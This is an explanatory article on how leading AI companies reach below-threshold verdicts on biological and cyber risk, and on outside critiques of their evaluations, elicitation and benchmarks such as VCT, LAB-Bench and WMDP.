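# Outside critiques of the evidence behind below-threshold biological and cyber verdicts

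## How companies declare a model below a danger threshold

Before they release a new AI model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published results of such tests and concluded that most of their new models fell short of the level that would require stronger protections. Outside analysts doubted that the results supported these below-threshold verdicts. Much of the dispute is about how a company gets from a test score to a verdict, and what it had promised to do if a model reached the threshold.

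Companies make their commitments about dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that December and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) the next May. These frameworks were voluntary, but California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

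Companies publish their test results in a report released with a new model, which some call a system card and others a model card. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, states in one sentence that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

### Where the thresholds lie

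A threshold is the level of capability at which a company's safety framework requires it to add stronger safeguards. Most thresholds are based on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as the internet. For example, if 30 out of 100 biology students can write a correct laboratory protocol using a search engine, and 45 out of 100 can do it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. For biology, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as converging on a shared "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model crosses it when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person needs to create a biological threat.

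The wording differed between companies and over time. OpenAI rewrote its definitions in the April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind rewrote its own twice that year, in the February and September editions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic kept the same sentence on weapons from the October 2024 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to the May 2025 edition. In the table, an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, and a hardened target is a well-defended system.

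| Company and date | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023: "High" | Gives "meaningfully improved assistance", so that anyone with basic training can create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new kind | Develops high-value exploits "against hardened targets without human intervention", or carries out a detailed attack plan alone |
| OpenAI, April 2025: "High" | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
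| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, such weapons | No formal threshold, only "ongoing assessment" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024: Critical Capability Levels | "Significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", or an expert to develop novel ones | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks |
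| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Significantly assists a "low-resourced actor", who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cuts that of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives uplift to "low to medium resourced actors", with additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |

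ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections, though people commonly speak of a model "reaching ASL-3". The capability that triggers these protections is called "CBRN-3", after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cyber entry in Anthropic's row is empty because the company had no formal cyber threshold. Its models therefore could not fall below one, and it is unclear what decision its cyber results were meant to inform.

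Nearly all of these definitions rely on imprecise words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Those are very different levels of danger, and the same test result could fall above the threshold under one reading and below it under the other. Google DeepMind's tenfold cost reduction was a rare numerical threshold, but the September rewording removed it.

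The point of comparison also varies. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021. A footnote in Google DeepMind's February text set the baseline as a world without generative AI for biological help, and as the AI technology of 2024 for help with high-impact cyberattacks. The choice of baseline can decide a verdict. Small improvements from one model to the next add up when measured against a fixed old baseline, but a model slightly better than its predecessor shows little uplift over last year's AI, however capable both are.

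### What a company had to do above the line

In 2024 OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after it added safeguards. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports Medium for weapons and Low for cybersecurity, and repeats the rule that the company could release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. If a model scored High before safeguards, the company also had to protect its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, against theft. OpenAI dropped the two lower grades in April 2025, but it still may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, banning accounts and checking identities.

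Under ASL-3, Anthropic must show that its protections withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that most attackers outside governments could not steal the weights. It expected the security part alone to take roughly 5–10% of its employees. If the protections were not ready, it could use stopgaps, such as answering with a weaker model in the risky field. Failing that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it would pause release or development, or add testing protocols, if a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready. By February 2025 it had softened this to a response plan that "may involve" a pause. A model past a misuse level still needed a safety case before general release, meaning a reviewable argument that the company had reduced the risk enough.

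A company that judged its model to be below the threshold avoided all of this. Under the September 2025 text, Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches no critical level acceptable to release with respect to severe risk. The company can release the model on schedule, without the extra filters that may also hinder legitimate biologists and security researchers. The companies were aware of the competition. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI remained more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether others did.

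The people who weighed the evidence were also responsible for the product. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and share their decision with the board. This overlap explains why outsiders wanted to see the reasoning, though it is not evidence that anyone distorted a verdict. Failing to rule out a danger can also disrupt a company's work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the grade above High, in its coming model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

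### From a threat to a verdict

The frameworks use different terms, but their reasoning follows much the same five steps, and each outside objection applies to one of them.

**Describing the threat.** The company sets out who might do harm, how, and what currently stops them. Anthropic requires itself to make "a compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and consequential combinations of attacker, method and obstacle. For example, someone with an undergraduate biology degree might try to produce a known virus but keep failing at the laboratory work. Complaints about vague thresholds apply to this step, since the description is incomplete until the company decides how many novices must succeed, and at what.

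**Choosing tests.** Companies can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins. OpenAI tests for sensitive information about five stages of making a biological threat, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, including questions on laboratory troubleshooting. It may add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. For hacking, a common stand-in is the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string of text. Critics object that answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one, that puzzles differ from defended networks, and that trials with human participants were too small or measured the wrong thing.

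To interpret a model's score, testers often compare it with a human baseline, which is the score that people, often experts, get on the same test. If virologists get 40% of a set of troubleshooting questions right and the model gets 55%, the model is above the human baseline. A sample scorecard in OpenAI's 2023 framework cites a model scoring well below humans on questions about hacking concepts as reassuring evidence.

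**Elicitation.** A model's score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to get its best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or extra training. A model may fail a hacking challenge with one attempt and no tools but solve it with a command line and ten attempts. Testers report repeated attempts as pass@n, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in n attempts. They may also test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task.

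OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract from a model, and still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic promises to consider the extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could afford. Critics who argue that test methods understate ability are in effect asking whether the companies followed their stated approaches.

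**Comparing the score with a pass mark.** A pass mark is the score, stated with a reason, at which the company would change its verdict. The frameworks contain something close to this. OpenAI has "indicative thresholds", performance levels fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the danger threshold. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which it sets to trigger early because a model may keep improving between rounds of tests. Critics of this step object that if a company publishes a score without a pass mark, readers can't tell whether the model fell just short of the mark or well below it.

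Companies use judgement as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI calls the decision a "holistic judgment" that also considers how sound the tests were, and its advisory group may declare the threshold crossed, declare it not crossed, or ask for deeper study. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". There is a decent case for judgement, because a flawed test should not force a decision either way. But judgement also lets a company keep the same verdict as scores rise, and outsiders have little means of checking that verdict because they see only what the company publishes.

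### What a failed test can prove

A company can declare a model below a danger threshold either because it has shown that the model is not dangerous or because it has not shown that the model is dangerous. The second claim is much easier to make truthfully, because even a company that ran no tests could make it.

Anthropic's written policy sets a stricter standard than OpenAI's for declaring a model below a threshold. Anthropic's tests must provide "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills", and without that evidence the company must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected a substantial period in which it would apply the stronger protections to models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI's advisory group "may conclude" that a model is not High if its automated test results stay below their indicative thresholds.

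The gap between the two claims became visible in mid-2025, when verdicts in biology began to change. OpenAI executives had predicted this in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that carries out tasks with software tools, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. A company that waited for proof of danger could have declared the model below the threshold on the same evidence.

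Whether a test can support the stronger claim depends on its design. A rule-out test is chosen because a model that fails it is very unlikely to be dangerous. For example, a model that gets basic questions about growing cells wrong will hardly be able to coach a novice through making a virus. Passing proves little, since many harmless textbooks contain the same answers. Other tests could show danger directly, for instance if novices with a model complete difficult laboratory work that similar novices without it cannot. A trial that finds no such difference is less informative, because it may have been too small or too short to detect a real effect.

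The difference can be put in numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of danger after a failed test = odds before × (chance that a dangerous model fails ÷ chance that a harmless model fails)

In an invented example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. On a good rule-out test, a dangerous model fails 5% of the time and a harmless one 80%. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.5%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 54%, and the company needs other evidence. If weak elicitation makes a dangerous model fail half the time, however, a failed test lowers the chance only to about 13.5%. The score in the system card would be the same in both cases, which is why critics focus so much on how companies ran their tests.

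Rule-out tests also stop being useful once they are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart, as when three successive models get 94%, 95% and 95% on the same biology exam. Every new model then passes, so the exam can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, but passing does not show that a model is dangerous either. A company that still wants to defend a below-threshold verdict has to find a harder test, on which failure would be evidence that the model is below the threshold, or gather slower evidence, such as trials in which people attempt the work with the model's help.

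## Who the outside reviewers were and what they examined

Four outside reviewers, none with inside access, produced much of the criticism of below-threshold verdicts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website about AI companies, and the research organisation Epoch AI read the system cards. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, read the safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence from both kinds of document and asked a panel of experts to grade the companies.

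### Zach Stein-Perlman's reading of the system cards

Stein-Perlman's main site, AI Lab Watch, tracked what AI companies did about safety. In May 2025 he started a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about their evaluations for dangerous capabilities. He thought that the companies ran and interpreted these evaluations poorly, and that some experts knew this but nobody had written it up. He made this argument that June in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

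Stein-Perlman looked in each company's card for why the company thought its test results indicated safety, and what results would have changed its mind. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests in biology without comparing the scores to those of humans. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. He found similar gaps in the biology and cyber sections of the OpenAI and Anthropic cards. He accepted that Google DeepMind's reported cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its verdict was right, but complained that it gave no pass mark.

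In the post, Stein-Perlman also accuses the companies of underestimating their models through poor elicitation, though his evidence for this is weaker. Anyone can check whether a card explains a verdict, but he wrote that there was too little public information to analyze elicitation systematically, and he called his own examples "cherry-picked". They show that poor elicitation happened, but not how common it was.

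One reader replied that someone has to decide what counts as a good test, and that Stein-Perlman's argument seemed a bit circular. This is a fair worry about some of his complaints, but it mostly doesn't apply to his minimum request, which was that companies publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. A company could do this using whatever standard it thinks right. Stein-Perlman also doubted that the whole subject mattered much, because he did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions.

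His main site took a broader view. AI Lab Watch gave each company a percentage in seven categories and combined them into a weighted score. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27%. It covered whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and also whether it is preparing to check that its models will behave well when the stakes are high. These were the scores in mid-July 2025:

| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
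|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 17% |
| Meta | 1% | 5% |
| xAI | 1% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 1% |

The overall score is a poor guide to the quality of a company's tests. OpenAI did better on risk assessment, but Google DeepMind finished ahead overall, mostly because it scored higher for safety research and planning. The percentages also don't measure how likely a verdict is to be correct. Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely "judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers.

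Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, according to a notice he added to it, and his later forum profile describes him as researching donation opportunities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. For those models, the debate was now about whether the safeguards worked.

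### Epoch AI's comparison of biology tests

In June 2025, within days of Stein-Perlman's post, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* by two of its researchers, Ho and Berg (2025). They started from Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and examined whether the companies' tests measure how far a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), they compared eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

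Stein-Perlman went through the cards company by company, whereas Ho and Berg organised their article by type of test. They weighed how much each type could reveal about the danger, whoever ran it. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that they considered some question sets much more informative than others. They favoured a test of the practical virology knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory over more general biology benchmarks.

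The two critiques also differ on biological risk. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's biology results seemed to suggest that its o3 model was dangerous, and wanted to know why the company disagreed. Ho and Berg argued that models quickly saturate the published benchmarks, but that the implications for biological risk are uncertain. They added that existing tests do not fully resolve the objections of people who are most sceptical that language models increase the risk at all. A reader could therefore accept their whole article and still think a below-threshold verdict was correct but badly supported. Their article covers biology but not the cyber verdicts.

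### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI scored the companies' safety frameworks, not their system cards, though it is often grouped with these critics. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all at SaferAI, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established risk management in other high-risk industries and sorted them into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They wanted to find out what each framework commits a company to do, because new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account.

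A framework score can't show whether a particular test result supports a particular verdict, because a company's tests can be better or worse than its framework. SaferAI's work is relevant to the dispute because it examines, among other things, whether a company turns its general risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index 2024* in December 2024, followed by editions of the *AI Safety Index* for Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. For each edition, the institute's staff collect public documents, send the companies a survey and summarise the evidence in grading sheets. Outside experts use these sheets to give each company a letter grade in six domains, from current harms to governance. The institute then averages the experts' grades.

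Risk Assessment is the domain that bears on below-threshold verdicts, and it has had six indicators since Summer 2025. Three cover the company's own work: whether it tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly it describes its elicitation, and whether it runs controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. The other three cover outsiders: whether independent experts review the company's tests, whether unaffiliated testers get meaningful access before release, and whether the company rewards people who find safety flaws in its models. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

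An A in this domain means very high confidence that the company's methods would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm. A B means high confidence, and a C means moderate confidence "with concerning gaps". A D means low confidence because the company's testing is limited, and an F means there is no credible basis for detecting dangerous capabilities.

In Summer 2025, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received an F. The panel found that only the top three companies had made meaningful efforts to find out whether their models posed large-scale risks. It praised Anthropic and OpenAI for testing helpful-only models, and Anthropic for being the only company to run a trial with human participants.

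Even so, one reviewer made much the same complaint as Stein-Perlman. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, the reviewer wrote that the reasoning linking a test to the risk, with its limitations, is "usually absent". A reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest score of any company still had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. On the institute's scale, even "low" confidence corresponds to a D, well below Anthropic's average of C+. Perhaps this reviewer gave Anthropic a D and others raised the average, or perhaps the reviewer used the scale loosely. Readers can't tell which, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

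The panel's evidence was also better suited to judging how much companies disclosed than whether their conclusions were sound. The institute's staff labelled Anthropic's account of its biology tests as highly detailed and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as moderately detailed. They counted 36 pages on severe risks in Anthropic's card, 16 in OpenAI's and 8 in Google DeepMind's. But a company can describe a test at length without explaining why the result is reassuring. The sheets for this domain covered seven companies in 11 pages, while Anthropic's card alone ran to more than 120. The experts could follow links to the originals, and had about two weeks to grade everything.

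The Index does not grade individual verdicts either. The Anthropic model in the Summer 2025 sheets was Claude Opus 4, which the company had released under ASL-3 because it could not rule out biological danger. Anthropic's C+ was therefore for how well the company looks for danger, and is weak evidence about whether it was right to declare some other model below the threshold.

### The grades over time

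These are the three leading companies' Risk Assessment grades in all four editions, with average scores where the institute gave them. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C+ (2.67) | C (2.10) | C (2.10) |
| Summer 2025 | C+ (2.5) | C (2.2) | C- (1.8) |
| Winter 2025 | B (3.18) | B (3.00) | C+ (2.68) |
| Summer 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ |

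The grades are too weak as evidence to show that companies improved in late 2025 and then slipped back. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that the panel had praised some well-designed experiments and strong elicitation. It also reported that Anthropic had not run a human trial in its latest round of testing, and that no company had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. Anthropic's grade still rose from C+ to B.

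The panel kept changing. It had seven members in 2024, then six, eight and seven, and only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on all four panels. Not every member grades every domain. If four people grade a company and one of them moves from a C to a B, the average rises by 0.25, most of the distance between a C and a C+. The first edition also used different indicators. It had indicators for risk assessments made before development and for researchers' access to models after release, but no separate indicator for elicitation or for independent review of a company's tests.

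The reviewers' written comments are more useful than the changes in letter grades, because a company can respond to or dispute them in a way that it can't with a C+. The Future of Life Institute reported that in Summer 2026 one panellist criticised the companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not discussing how they chose which risks to test. Two others thought that OpenAI covered the widest range of risks.

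### How far to trust the reviewers

*Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, proposes that evaluators state their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. It found that most evaluation reports omit this information. The same standard is reasonable for the critics.

The reviewers' lack of access is the most serious limitation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does poor work or discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stein-Perlman also said that some practices he criticised might be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggest. Relying on public documents also exposes companies that publish more to more criticism. Stein-Perlman could criticise OpenAI's biology scores because OpenAI had released them, whereas Meta said it had tested its Llama 4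 models for biological and cyber risks but shared no results. The Index partly corrects for this by giving low grades to companies that disclose little.

Several reviewers also already had strong views on the subject. Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he was worried about powerful AI "causing an existential catastrophe". SaferAI believes that AI companies should meet the risk management standards of older dangerous industries, a position that a company might reject.

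The Future of Life Institute is openly a campaigning organisation. Max Tegmark, who leads it and invited the first panel, said at the release of the 2026 edition that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Since Winter 2025 the Index has recorded whether companies endorse the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. In 2024 the institute also deducted one grade step from companies that did not engage with its survey, and OpenAI declined to take part. Both measures belong to the domain on transparency and information sharing, so they can lower a company's overall grade but not its grade for Risk Assessment.

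The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, but they were not necessarily neutral about AI. Revanur is the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Krueger's work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction. People with these commitments may well find an ambiguous result more alarming than others would, just as a company with a product to release may find it less so. This matters more when readers can't check the criticism themselves. They can check a claim by Stein-Perlman that a card gives no pass mark by looking at the card, but they have no comparable way to check a C+ from the panel.

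The reviewers are also not fully independent of one another. In Summer 2025 the Index used SaferAI's analysis of safety frameworks, but the panel did the grading. Later editions used SaferAI's indicators, and in 2026 SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence. The Index also drew on AI Lab Watch for its list of companies' safety research. Stein-Perlman thanked Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, for suggestions on his June post, and the Index cites an article by Adler in its material on elicitation.

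Agreement between SaferAI and the Index about a framework is therefore not much stronger evidence than SaferAI's opinion alone. The overlap is smaller for the system cards. AI Lab Watch and the Index ranked the three leaders in the same order for risk assessment in July 2025, with Anthropic first and Google DeepMind third, and the Index does not list Stein-Perlman's scores among the material it incorporated. But Stein-Perlman, Epoch AI and the panel all worked from the same published cards, so a misreported score in a card would have misled all three.

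## Biology question tests as evidence about weapons risk

Much of the biology evidence in the companies' cards comes from question tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and a program marks the answers. Ho and Berg estimated that these tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But critics object that a test score is a poor stand-in for the danger that the thresholds describe. The objection has four premises:

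1. The thresholds concern uplift.
2. Question tests measure whether a model can answer questions about biology.
3. A model can answer such questions well and still give little real help, because the person also has to ask the right things, understand the answers, do the work by hand and have a laboratory to do it in.
4. The companies relied heavily on question tests when they judged their models to be below the thresholds.

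If these premises are true, a score on a question test may give little support to a verdict. The companies' own frameworks establish that the thresholds concern uplift, but the other premises are more open to argument because some question tests are much closer to practical work than others, people disagree about how much the hands-on part matters, and the figures for the companies' reliance on these tests are based on a small count.

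Ho and Berg took one recent card from each company and sorted its biology tests by type. They found that four of the ten tests for Claude Opus 4 had set answers and automatic marking, as did two of four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and four of five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few tests, the percentages depend on how one counts. Ho and Berg treated four parts of one test in Anthropic's card as a single test, and counting them separately would have raised Anthropic's share from 40% to 54%. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman counted six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with Ho and Berg's four.

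The share of a company's tests that are quizzes also doesn't show how much the quizzes influenced its verdict. A company could run eight quizzes and base its verdict on a single exercise with experts. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic mostly did not say which tests its verdict depended on, so readers of its card can't correct for this.

Companies had good reasons to use question tests. Ho and Berg point out that these are the only biology evaluations whose scores can be easily compared over time and between companies. The best-known tests also have published example questions, so outsiders can judge what they measure.

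### The three commonest public tests

**The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)** comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. According to Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, the model reads a description of a problem in a virology laboratory and decides which of several factors are relevant to fixing it. Many questions include images. SecureBio wrote the questions so that the answers would not be on the internet, and aimed them at tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down.

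In the format SecureBio recommends, a solver must select every true statement in a list and none of the false ones. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 got 43.8%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave the test to people with little biology experience, who got 5.1% with the internet alone.

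The experts' low score partly reflects this marking. If each question had five statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the virologist would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would get 44% of the questions right. In this invented example, the model doubles the experts' score by being 11 percentage points better at each judgement. It is still clearly ahead of the experts, but by less than the headline scores suggest.

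**LAB-Bench**, from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures how useful a model would be as an assistant in biology research. Companies usually report the parts on laboratory procedures, DNA and protein sequences, planning cloning experiments, and reading scientific figures. Each question has one correct option. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 60.5%, while novices who could consult models scored 42.2%.

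For the questions about procedures, FutureHouse inserted errors into published instructions and asked the solver to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also note that someone planning an attack could look up the correct version. OpenAI used its own variant of these questions, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

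**The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP)** is closest to an ordinary exam. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) presented 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. They intended the test as a rough measure of hazardous knowledge and as a target for "unlearning", techniques for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Because they planned to publish the questions, they filtered out sensitive material and asked about neighbouring topics instead. A perfect score therefore shows that a model knows those topics, but only suggests that it knows the dangerous material itself.

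Ho and Berg ranked the VCT well above LAB-Bench and WMDP because its questions deal with practical virology, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. In June 2025 they judged that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated but the VCT was not. Anthropic had called the VCT saturated in its card for Claude 4 because the model scored above the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score on record was below 50% and they found it implausible that half the questions were faulty.

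Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 60.5% on LAB-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with the test being saturated. Perhaps only some parts of it were saturated, or the result depended on how the testers ran the models. Either way, the ranking seems right, because it depends mainly on what the questions are about. But the VCT also has an important limit, because, as Cai acknowledges, it measures a model's response to a single message, whereas a person working on a real experiment would ask for help many times, often without knowing which details to mention.

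### Why a high score shows less than a low one

Li and colleagues in effect presented WMDP as a rule-out test. They wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Ho and Berg see the same limitation in public biology tests generally.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. In another invented example, the chance that a model gives real uplift is again 20% before testing. A model that gives real uplift would score high 95% of the time, and one that does not would still score high 60% of the time.

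chance of real uplift after a high score = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

chance of real uplift after a low score = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 3%

The low score removes most of the concern, while the high score raises it by only eight percentage points. How much a high score adds depends on how often models that give no real uplift also score well. Only that rate changes in the table, where the starting chance of 20% and the 95% stay fixed.

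| Chance that a model without real uplift scores high | Chance of real uplift after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 2% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

A test that requires practical know-how, such as the VCT, should be nearer the top row because fewer harmless models would do well on it. A saturated test is in the bottom row, where the result doesn't change the estimate. As models improve at biology in general, a test moves down the table even though its questions stay the same.

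Each further test of the same kind adds less evidence than the first, because a model trained on a lot of biology text will tend to do well on all of them. If a model got high scores on four tests like the one in the middle row, and the results were independent, the chance of real uplift would rise from 20% to 61%. Since the results are related, the true figure would be much closer to the 28% from a single test. This matters most for Google DeepMind, whose card for Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted largely of such tests.

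### Three conclusions from ambiguous scores

By 2025 the leading models were getting high scores on these tests, so low scores could mostly no longer be used as reassurance. Critics of the companies and sceptics about the danger then drew different conclusions.

Stein-Perlman was concerned that expert-level scores do not rule out danger. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he raised this concern about both OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had declared below its biology threshold. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it released with stronger protections, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

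Ho and Berg thought the test results, particularly the scores above those of expert virologists on the VCT, made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They did not consider the results strong evidence of this, but concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections for Opus 4 as a precaution.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues considered the case for danger itself weak. They reviewed the published research on whether language models help people obtain information for a biological attack. The studies were few and small, and those that compared models with the internet had not shown a clear difference. They also argued that obtaining information is typically only an early stage of an attack. An attacker still has to produce and release the biological agent, which takes specialist training,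 materials and a well-equipped laboratory. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain of steps instead of concentrating on models' knowledge of biology.

The paper came out in December 2024 and reviewed studies that used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, well before the 2025 results. Small studies can also easily miss a real effect. Several of the paper's authors worked at AI companies, including Cohere and Mistral, which might have preferred lighter rules, although others were at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The paper's argument that an attack takes more than information doesn't depend on which models were current.

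Much of the disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. Suppose everyone accepted the example's 28% chance that a model has the dangerous skills. Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence that the model lacks them, and a 28% chance that it has them does not meet that standard. Peppin and colleagues wanted scientific evidence that models increase the risk before governments shape policy around it, and the 28% figure does not provide that either.

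The objection that question tests don't measure uplift therefore limits what both companies and critics can conclude from them. A company that dismisses an expert-level score on this ground cannot then cite the same tests to support a below-threshold verdict, and needs other evidence that the model gives little help. A critic who thinks the tests are poor measures of uplift should not treat a high score as proof that a company released a dangerous model. Stein-Perlman mostly avoided this mistake, since his main demand was for the companies to explain their reasoning.

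### Hands-on skill and access to laboratories

Sceptics give two main reasons why a knowledgeable model might not help much in practice. The first is that laboratory work takes physical skill. A person can read exactly how to measure a tiny volume of liquid or keep a culture free of contamination, and still get it wrong many times. Researchers call this skill "somatic" tacit knowledge because people acquire it through physical practice. A written test can't measure whether a model helps with it.

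Ho and Berg accept that this is a real gap, but think sceptics may overstate it. They note that virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses treat physical skill as one obstacle among several rather than the central one. They add that much tacit knowledge is not physical. For example, knowing which of five plausible causes probably ruined an experiment takes judgement, which a model can convey in words. Anyone who believes that tacit knowledge in general is the main barrier should therefore become more worried when models do well on the VCT.

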